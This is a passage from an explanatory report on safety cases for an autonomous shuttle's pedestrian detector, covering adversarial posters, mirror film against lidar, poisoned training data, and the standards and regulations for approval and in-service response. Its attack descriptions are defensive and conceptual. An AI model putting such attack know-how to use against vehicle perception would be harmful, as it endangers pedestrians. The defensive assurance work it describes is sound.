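The example also shows how an attack could enter in stage 4. To save time, the team starts from a network already trained for an autonomous truck, and justifies this by the similarity of the driving scenes. That is a sensible engineering reason, but the team would also need evidence that the truck's network did not contain a backdoor.

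Stage 5 comes closest to covering attacks, because Paterson and colleagues want testers to gather verification data with "an adversarial mindset". They mean difficult but realistic cases, such as a partly hidden sign in fog. Testers could extend this approach to deliberate attacks. If developers have to compress the model in stage 6 to fit the vehicle's computer, they would need to repeat the attacks on the compressed version.

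### The SMIRK pedestrian-braking case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases, so *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) is unusually useful. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. Its software and data are public, along with a complete AMLAS case for its learned component. The case draws on 34 documents and other items, even though SMIRK is restricted to country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

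When the radar finds an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a camera model decides whether it is a pedestrian. Among other requirements, the model must miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 m, and in 99% of five-frame sequences it must miss a pedestrian within 80 m in no more than one frame. The team generated 4,928 simulated scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with objects such as cones and cubes.

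Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case leaves out attackers. They followed ISO 21448, which excludes deliberate attacks, and therefore gave security a low priority. The case is complete for its stated scope, but it offers no assurance against an adversarial poster, and any case that copied its structure would have the same gap.

One requirement is that the model must identify pedestrians whatever their appearance, which taken literally includes someone wearing a jacket designed to fool it. But the data contain only eight human figures, such as a child and a construction worker, so the evidence supports a much narrower claim than the requirement makes. An assessor would need to catch this gap even if nobody were attacking the system.

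SMIRK also has a "safety cage" that could help an attacker. After the camera model reports a pedestrian, a second model checks whether the image resembles the training data, and the system can reject the detection if it doesn't. This is meant to stop the car braking for a traffic cone. But a strange pattern beside a real pedestrian might make the image look unfamiliar, so that the cage discards a correct detection. Borg and colleagues did not test this. Unlike a car with SMIRK, the shuttle has no driver who could still brake.

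### What UL 4600 asks for

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that first appeared in 2020, makes the safety case its central requirement. It lists many topics, including machine learning, training data, other road users and maintenance, and grades them from mandatory to recommended. It doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance or prescribe a design. Developers have to address each required topic or justify leaving it out, and an independent assessor checks the result. Developers also need measurable indicators that would show if a claim stopped being true in service.

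UL 4600 requires a security plan but largely leaves the methods for handling attacks to security standards. An assessor could therefore object if the shuttle's safety case ignored hostile inputs. But UL 4600 doesn't specify how large a poster the shuttle must withstand, so the developers would still have to justify their own robustness requirement.

### An argument about the poster

The shuttle's safety case needs a branch for the claim "a pedestrian is not missed because of an adversarial input". "Missed" means the shuttle doesn't start braking in time, and the claim applies only under the threat model and driving conditions in the robustness requirement. The argument is that a poster causes a miss only if it hides the pedestrian from the camera's tracker and the lidar-based checker also fails to brake. Four smaller claims support this argument.

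| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. The threat model covers the attackers the shuttle will meet | Threat analysis with outside review; depot access records | Attackers use one flat printed object and cannot touch the shuttle | Somebody invents another kind of attack |
| B. The tracker confirms the pedestrian by 30 m on at least 999 of 1,000 attacked approaches | 3,000 approaches without a failure for each pattern the attack team designed | Real attackers do no better than eight person-weeks of expert work | Somebody works for longer or is lucky |
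| C. If the camera misses the pedestrian, the checker brakes | Proof for every lidar beam that returns properly; tests against both sensors at once | Printed objects do not affect the lidar | Fog, or clothing that absorbs laser light |
| D. The operator removes a working poster within hours | Drills in which staff time the removal of harmless test posters | Somebody recognises the poster as suspicious | Posters on private property |

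Suppose the poster stands at a crossing where shuttles have to brake for a pedestrian 500 times a day. The camera misses one pedestrian in 1,000, and the lidar misses one in 10,000 for unrelated reasons. Both would miss the same pedestrian about once in 55 years, even if nobody took the poster down. An assessor might well accept that rate.

Poisoned data, which this threat model rules out, needs its own branch.

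#### When the attacker brings a mirror

Now suppose the attacker sticks mirror film on part of the board, which, as described earlier, can hide real obstacles from a lidar. If this board hides the pedestrian from both sensors half the time, the shuttles will miss about 250 people a day at that crossing. The operator would presumably stop the service after the first collision, but the estimate of one miss in 55 years would already have been wrong when the board went up.

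Claims B and C were supposed to back each other up, but both depended on the attacker using only ink and paper. Claim D limits how long the attack lasts, but at this rate even an hour is too long. None of the evidence was false, since the tracker still resists printed posters as well as the tests showed, and the proof about the checker already excluded very reflective surfaces.

This is a common cause failure in the argument rather than the hardware. To look for one, a reviewer can suppose that each assumption in turn is false and cross out every claim that depends on it. If this removes two claims that are meant to protect against each other's failure, the developers need another safeguard or better evidence for the assumption. Here they could test an attack with reflective boards and, if it succeeded, add a sensor that a mirror doesn't fool.

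BSI (2025) recommends something similar in a guide to combined safety and cybersecurity work, which lists common assumptions with indicators that a team can measure and test. One possible indicator, how often the camera and the lidar disagree, would reveal many attacks on one sensor but would miss a board that made both show an empty road. Regularly inspecting the route for reflective objects would be a better check on this assumption.

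### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, one of the developers of STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that engineers should instead try to show that it is unsafe. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. An official review in 2009 severely criticised the safety case and found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway".

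Johnson and Kelly warn that engineers who judge a field other than their own are prone to confirmation bias and overconfidence. Attackers probably make this worse, since a safety engineer might think an argument is strong because they don't know how an attacker would defeat it.

Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias doesn't come from writing the argument down. A team working through a standard's checklist can be just as keen to find that it has passed, and its reasoning is harder to criticise because nobody has recorded it. That is fair, but a written argument helps only if someone is assigned to challenge it. For claims that depend on completeness, Bandur and colleagues would require a second claim that an independent team of experts searched for anything missing and found nothing. As with a failed attack on the detector, the strength of this evidence depends on how hard the team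 looked.

Borg and colleagues had several people inspect SMIRK's requirements separately, then estimated how many problems they had all missed with a technique biologists use to count wild animals. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 problems in the shuttle's safety case, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's problems, and so probably found about half of all the problems, which suggests a total of 30. The two reviewers have found 25, so about five remain. The estimate is likely to be too low, because both reviewers will notice the obvious problems and miss the obscure ones. For example, two safety engineers who had never designed an adversarial poster could find nearly the same problems and both miss the mirror.

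Secrecy makes independent review harder. If the full safety case would help an attacker, the developers can show it to fewer people, and the people they trust most are often those who already agree with them. They could publish the claims and the threat model, keep the successful attack patterns confidential, and give outside reviewers supervised access to the unpublished material.

### Can anyone measure confidence in a safety case?

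Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during software Development* lists as a shared principle that teams should state the results of safety and security assessments with a measure of confidence. Such a measure is easy to give for a count of failed attacks but much harder to give for a claim such as "the threat model is right".

One proposal is a *Bayesian belief network*, a diagram of linked statements, each with a probability that depends on the statements linked to it. When new evidence arrives, the analyst recalculates the probabilities. In *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia (2020) used such a network in a case study that linked requirements from IEC 61508 with requirements from the Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating the security of computer products.

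A small version for the poster needs only three numbers. Suppose the team is 90% sure that its threat model is right. If it is, they are 99% sure that the shuttle is safe enough against posters, and if it isn't, they are 50% sure. Their overall confidence is

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941

More testing might raise the 99% to 99.9%, which would bring the total to only 0.949. Investigating the threat model until the team was 99% sure of it would raise the total to 0.985. The team therefore has good reason to spend its next month on the threat model rather than on more test approaches.

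It is much less useful for deciding whether the shuttle is safe enough. The 90% is a judgement, and a colleague who put it at 70% would get a total of 0.843 from the same evidence. Experience in service might not settle the disagreement. Even if the threat model were wrong, the shuttle might have a 95% chance of going a year without a successful attack, because nobody tried. After such a year, Bayes' rule would raise the team's 90% only to about 90.5%.

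The analyst also has to account for evidence that shares a weakness. The safety team might cite low rates of missed pedestrians and the security team might cite failed attacks, but if both used the same test track and the same three mannequins, treating their results as independent in the network would overstate the total confidence. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed proposed methods of calculating confidence and showed that the methods could give implausible answers. They wanted more validation before anyone relied on them to approve a critical system.

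Supporters can reply that assessors make these judgements anyway, and that with a network they at least have to state their numbers openly, so colleagues can challenge them. That is a good reason to use a network inside the team. The shuttle's assessor should still see the assumptions and doubts in full, because a total of 0.941 would not show that two of the claims hold only if nobody brings a mirror.

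## Gaining approval and keeping the assurance valid in service

The developers also have to convince people outside the company that the shuttle is safe. In Europe, Japan and many other countries, a government *approval authority* examines each new type of vehicle before anyone can sell it, usually with help from a *technical service*, a testing organisation that the authority appoints.

### The UN regulations on cybersecurity and updates

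UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) makes cybersecurity a condition of approval. The authority first audits how the manufacturer manages security and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. It then checks documents on the vehicle type's suppliers, risks, protective measures and tests, and it tests a vehicle to confirm that the measures exist. It must refuse approval if the manufacturer failed to assess the risks exhaustively, protect against the ones it found, or test the protection sufficiently.

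It is less clear whether this covers an adversarial poster. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Its list of threats includes interference with sensors, but under a heading about connectivity. The entries on servers, communications, updates, vehicle data and software development mention neither adversarial examples nor poisoned training data, although a bribed labeller might count as a compromised supply. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority that knew about adversarial posters could require the shuttle's developers to analyse them.

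The authority might still approve the shuttle without testing it against a poster, because it selects tests by sampling, with a focus on risks that the manufacturer's own assessment rated as high. Designing a new poster had a risk value of only 2 out of 5 in the earlier threat analysis.

UN Regulation 156 requires manufacturers to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each vehicle runs, and check before release whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, a guide from Britain's approval authority, the Vehicle Certification Agency, lists ISO 24089 as the closest standard to the regulation. The regulation helps a retrained model reach the right shuttles intact, but it doesn't specify how well the model must detect pedestrians.

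### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, countries at a UN forum voted for the first global rules on fully automated vehicles. According to the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), draft Regulation 185 counts as adopted and enters into force six months after 30 July 2026, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. It was therefore not yet in force in early December, and the earliest likely date is the end of January 2027. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported in July that the rules would take effect in about a month, which is earlier than the notice allows.

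The regulation requires an automated vehicle to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. According to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation relies more on audited safety management, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. The shuttle's safety case would therefore be central to its application. Most adversarial posters would not fool a human driver, so an assessor could reasonably ask about them when comparing the shuttle with a careful driver.

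Countries in the 1958 vehicle agreement recognise each other's approvals, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so the shuttle would need only one. Even with approval, national law determines whether a driverless service may operate on public roads. The European Union has also had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*.

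Details of the UN rules are still changing. Official guidance is due for adoption in March 2027, according to papers summarised by GlobalAutoRegs. In September the UK pointed out that some requirements in the regulation had no matching provisions on how to assess them. Two authorities could therefore demand different evidence for the same requirement.

### The EU AI Act and machinery law

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is unusual among these laws because it names specific attacks on machine learning. It requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures against data poisoning, poisoned pre-trained components and adversarial examples, but it sets no test or success rate.

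Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to the shuttle. The act leaves road vehicles under their own approval law, but requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes vehicle rules on AI safety components. An authority therefore can't refuse to approve the shuttle under Article 15, though a future amendment to the vehicle rules could include similar duties.

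The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had also postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that the act lists by use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 will not apply directly to the shuttle on either date.

The same pedestrian detector on a driverless factory tug would come under the EU Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. It requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. This wording covers an attack with a poster more naturally than a definition based on cyber threats does.

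Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) explain in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* that an independent *notified body* must always check a safety component that keeps learning in use. It may also have to check a detector that stops learning before sale if no official European standard covers the detector. Under the original AI Act, a safety component counted as high-risk only if its product law required an outside check, so the tug's detector could lose its high-risk status when a committee finished a standard, even though the detector had not changed.

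That analysis predates the Digital Omnibus, so before relying on it, the tug's manufacturer should check whether the amended act still applies the high-risk duties to machinery directly or, as with road vehicles, only through its own product law.

### The United States

The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. The US voted for a parallel version of the UN rules under a 1998 agreement, but Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that this version takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* had sought views on the draft to inform the government's position. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance, may add a chapter on safety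 cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. For now, an American assessor of the shuttle would work for the manufacturer, an insurer or a city, and would get most of their powers from a contract.

### What an assessor can demand

Regulation 155 gives an assessor more power than a reader would expect from its list of threats. Manufacturers must supply enough information for proper checks, even when it is commercially secret, and the authority must refuse approval if they don't. The table shows how an assessor could use these provisions on the shuttle.

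| Evidence to request | Basis in Regulation 155 | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| A threat analysis that includes posters, mirrors and poisoned data | Exhaustive risk assessment | A list of network attacks |
| The attack team's full records, including failed attempts | Sufficient testing before approval | An average score under one standard attack |
| The origin of images, labels and pre-trained models | Management of supplier risks | A supplier's general security certificate |
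| Sensor recordings, and a drill in which analysts use them | Ability to investigate attacks | Network logs |
| A plan for a newly published attack, with names and deadlines | Mitigation within a reasonable time | A promise to monitor the literature |

An assessor also has to understand the answers. UNECE requires authorities to employ people with cybersecurity skills and knowledge of automotive risk assessment, and gives ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 as examples. An assessor would not learn from these standards how to recognise a weak adversarial attack. Few people know safety, security and machine learning well, so an authority will usually need a team.

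A team can still fail if nobody in it understands how the parts fit together. The British electrical engineering body IET's *Code of Practice Cyber Security and Safety* (2020) warns that many companies bring safety and security risks together only at a level of management that may lack the technical competence to judge them. An approval authority could easily have the same problem. It could check for this by giving its team a practice report with a planted flaw, such as an attack test run with the tracker switched off, and seeing whether anyone noticed.

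Even good evidence may not secure approval. Wolny and colleagues doubt that following current guidance on safety cases guarantees acceptance by notified bodies. The shuttle's developers should therefore agree the threat model and the pass mark with the authority before starting months of testing.

### Patching quickly and testing thoroughly

Security teams try to fix a known weakness within days because attackers can read reports of it too, but safety teams analyse and test every change first because a hasty repair can cause an accident. The IET recommends that the business make a conscious, risk-based decision whenever safety and security goals conflict. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe" but doesn't give a number of days.

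The conflict is mild for a patch to the operator's booking system, which doesn't affect driving, but much worse for a learned model. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues point out in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2024) that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters and makes earlier proofs and validation obsolete. A programmer can often show that a small code change affects only one function, but retraining the shuttle's detector on posters could change how it detects people in wheelchairs at dusk.

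Meeting the earlier robustness requirement takes about 3,000 failure-free approaches for each attack pattern. If each approach takes three minutes to stage, each pattern takes 150 hours. Four test vehicles running ten hours a day would need nearly four days per pattern, or about 75 days for 20 patterns. A developer with that fleet could not release a fully tested model in the same week as the report.

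The Netherlands has proposed regulating AI through a management system that covers data, training, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the aim is to avoid product-specific AI tests and re-approval of model updates. This would remove one delay, but developers would still need to do their own 75 days of testing. The public would also depend more on the manufacturer's tests to catch anything that retraining had made worse.

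The shuttle's developers can avoid most of the conflict by preparing restrictions in advance. If they have analysed and tested a slow mode, and the authority has approved it with the vehicle, the operator can switch it on within minutes. The restriction then protects people while the developers test the repair properly.

### From a published attack to a revised safety case

Suppose a research group publishes a printable 1.5 m² pattern, with a video in which a shuttle's camera fails to detect a pedestrian. The head of the security response team decides whether the report is credible. The video shows the current software version, so she asks the attack team to reproduce the failure.

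By Tuesday evening the attack team has printed the pattern and staged 30 approaches. In nine of them, the tracker hasn't confirmed the pedestrian by the time the shuttle is 30 m away. Allowing for chance, the true rate is probably at least 15%, which is 150 times the limit in the requirement. More runs would give a more precise estimate but wouldn't change the decision. The security engineers raise the risk value from 2 to 5 because anybody can now print the pattern.

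The safety engineers recalculate the safety case's estimate for a busy crossing with the camera missing 30% of pedestrians near the poster. It changes from one missed pedestrian in 55 years to one about every 67 days. Twenty posters at similar crossings would cause one missed pedestrian about every three days. The safety manager withdraws the claim that the tracker resists printed patterns.

The person who signs the safety case chooses the restriction that evening. Because the pattern doesn't affect the lidar, she keeps the fleet in service but limits the shuttles to 30 km/h near crossings, since they can stop in 10 m from that speed. She also suspends them in fog, when the lidar can't make up for the camera. If the pattern affected the lidar too, stopping the whole fleet would be right. The operator's control room applies the restriction and sends staff to inspect the busiest crossings.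 The control room may tighten the restriction at any time, but only she can lift it. She also informs the approval authority.

The European Commission suggested in October that manufacturers have an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Such a plan would be useful in this attack because all 10,000 shuttles have the weakness at the same time.

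The head of perception then decides how to retrain the model. Training only on the published pattern would probably leave the model vulnerable to similar ones, so his team generates many patterns of its own. The team shouldn't import the research group's images, because someone could publish an attack that works to get poisoned images into the training set. The data manager approves and signs the new training set.

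An independent test manager decides whether the new model passes. She replays 100,000 recorded approaches, on which the old model missed 100 pedestrians and the new one misses 60. The new model misses fewer overall, but the old model detected 25 of those 60. These 25 misses are regression faults of the kind the golf-cart team found, and many involve people pushing prams. She rejects the model, and the developers add pictures of prams to the training data and retrain it. The second version has no such pattern in its errors. The attack team then designs new posters against it, and the test drivers repeat the approaches with both sensors running.

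About four months after the report, the safety engineers revise the safety case. They record the new test results and why the old claim failed, because an attack team that missed the published pattern may miss the next one. An independent assessor reviews the changes and the signatory accepts them. Under Regulation 155, the approval authority then decides whether the existing approval covers the new model or further assessment is needed.

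The release manager installs the model on 100 shuttles first. In two weeks they drive about 7,700 hours, and if no dangerous failures occur, he can be 95% confident that the rate of such failures is below one in 2,600 hours. That bound is far too weak to show that the model is safe, but the trial would reveal a gross mistake before the update reached the other 9,900 shuttles. The signatory lifts the restriction for each shuttle once it has the new model.

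### Recognising an attack in the field

Unlike the research group, a real attacker probably wouldn't announce the pattern. The operator would see only that a camera had missed a pedestrian, which also happens without an attack.

Accidental misses should be scattered across the network, whereas an adversarial poster causes repeated misses in one place. Suppose the camera and lidar disagree by accident about one pedestrian in 1,000. A crossing where vehicles must detect 500 pedestrians a day would have one disagreement every two days on average. If an alarm sounds when a crossing has five disagreements in a day, 100 such crossings would produce about one false alarm every two months. A poster that works 30% of the time would trigger the alarm after about 17 pedestrians, in less than an hour.

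An analyst can then replay the recordings with the poster blanked out. If the model detects the pedestrian, the poster caused the miss, but it could still be an ordinary advertisement. The analyst can paste it into recordings from other streets and compare its effect with that of other posters of the same size. A pattern designed as an attack should hide people in many scenes, while an advertisement that does so by accident will probably work in only a few. This evidence can't prove intent, so the operator should also find out who put the poster up. The developers have to repair the weakness either way, but if the poster was an attack, they should expect the attacker to return with a different one.

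All this depends on keeping the right recordings. Regulation 155 requires vehicles to provide data for investigating attacks. A careless assessor could accept network logs, but investigating an attack that uses a poster requires raw camera and lidar data from before and after each disagreement.

The alarm won't detect the mirror attack described earlier, which deceives both sensors, but near misses might reveal it. A European Commission study summarised by GlobalAutoRegs tested simple indicators on recorded driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Following distance separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. But if the shuttle calculates distances from its own object list, a pedestrian hidden by the attack won't reduce any of them. The operator would need other signs, such as people who first appear on the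 list at 10 m, or complaints from pedestrians who had to jump out of the way.

The reporting rules are also unsettled. A July draft described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit, whereas the earlier wording covered only compromised units. A poster that fools the model does not compromise the unit, so it would be reportable only under the new wording, and only if the authority accepts that fooling a model threatens the computer that runs it. The shuttle's developers would be wise to report it anyway.

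An annual review of the threat analysis is too slow for some events. The developers should reopen the analysis whenever somebody publishes an attack on a similar sensor or model, the shuttle's software is leaked, or an alarm remains unexplained. They should also reopen it when they make changes themselves, such as using a new sensor, hiring a new labelling contractor, or adding a route past mirrored buildings. The person who signs the safety case should decide whether the shuttles can run normally during the review.

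Someone also has to do this work for as long as the shuttles are on the road. Regulation 155 extends security management beyond the end of production, but according to GlobalAutoRegs, Germany asked in May 2026 what happens if a manufacturer ceases operations. If that happened, an operator could still slow its shuttles after a new attack is published, but it might have nobody to retrain the model. Before buying 10,000 shuttles, the operator should secure access to the training data and test records, and the right to hire another developer.
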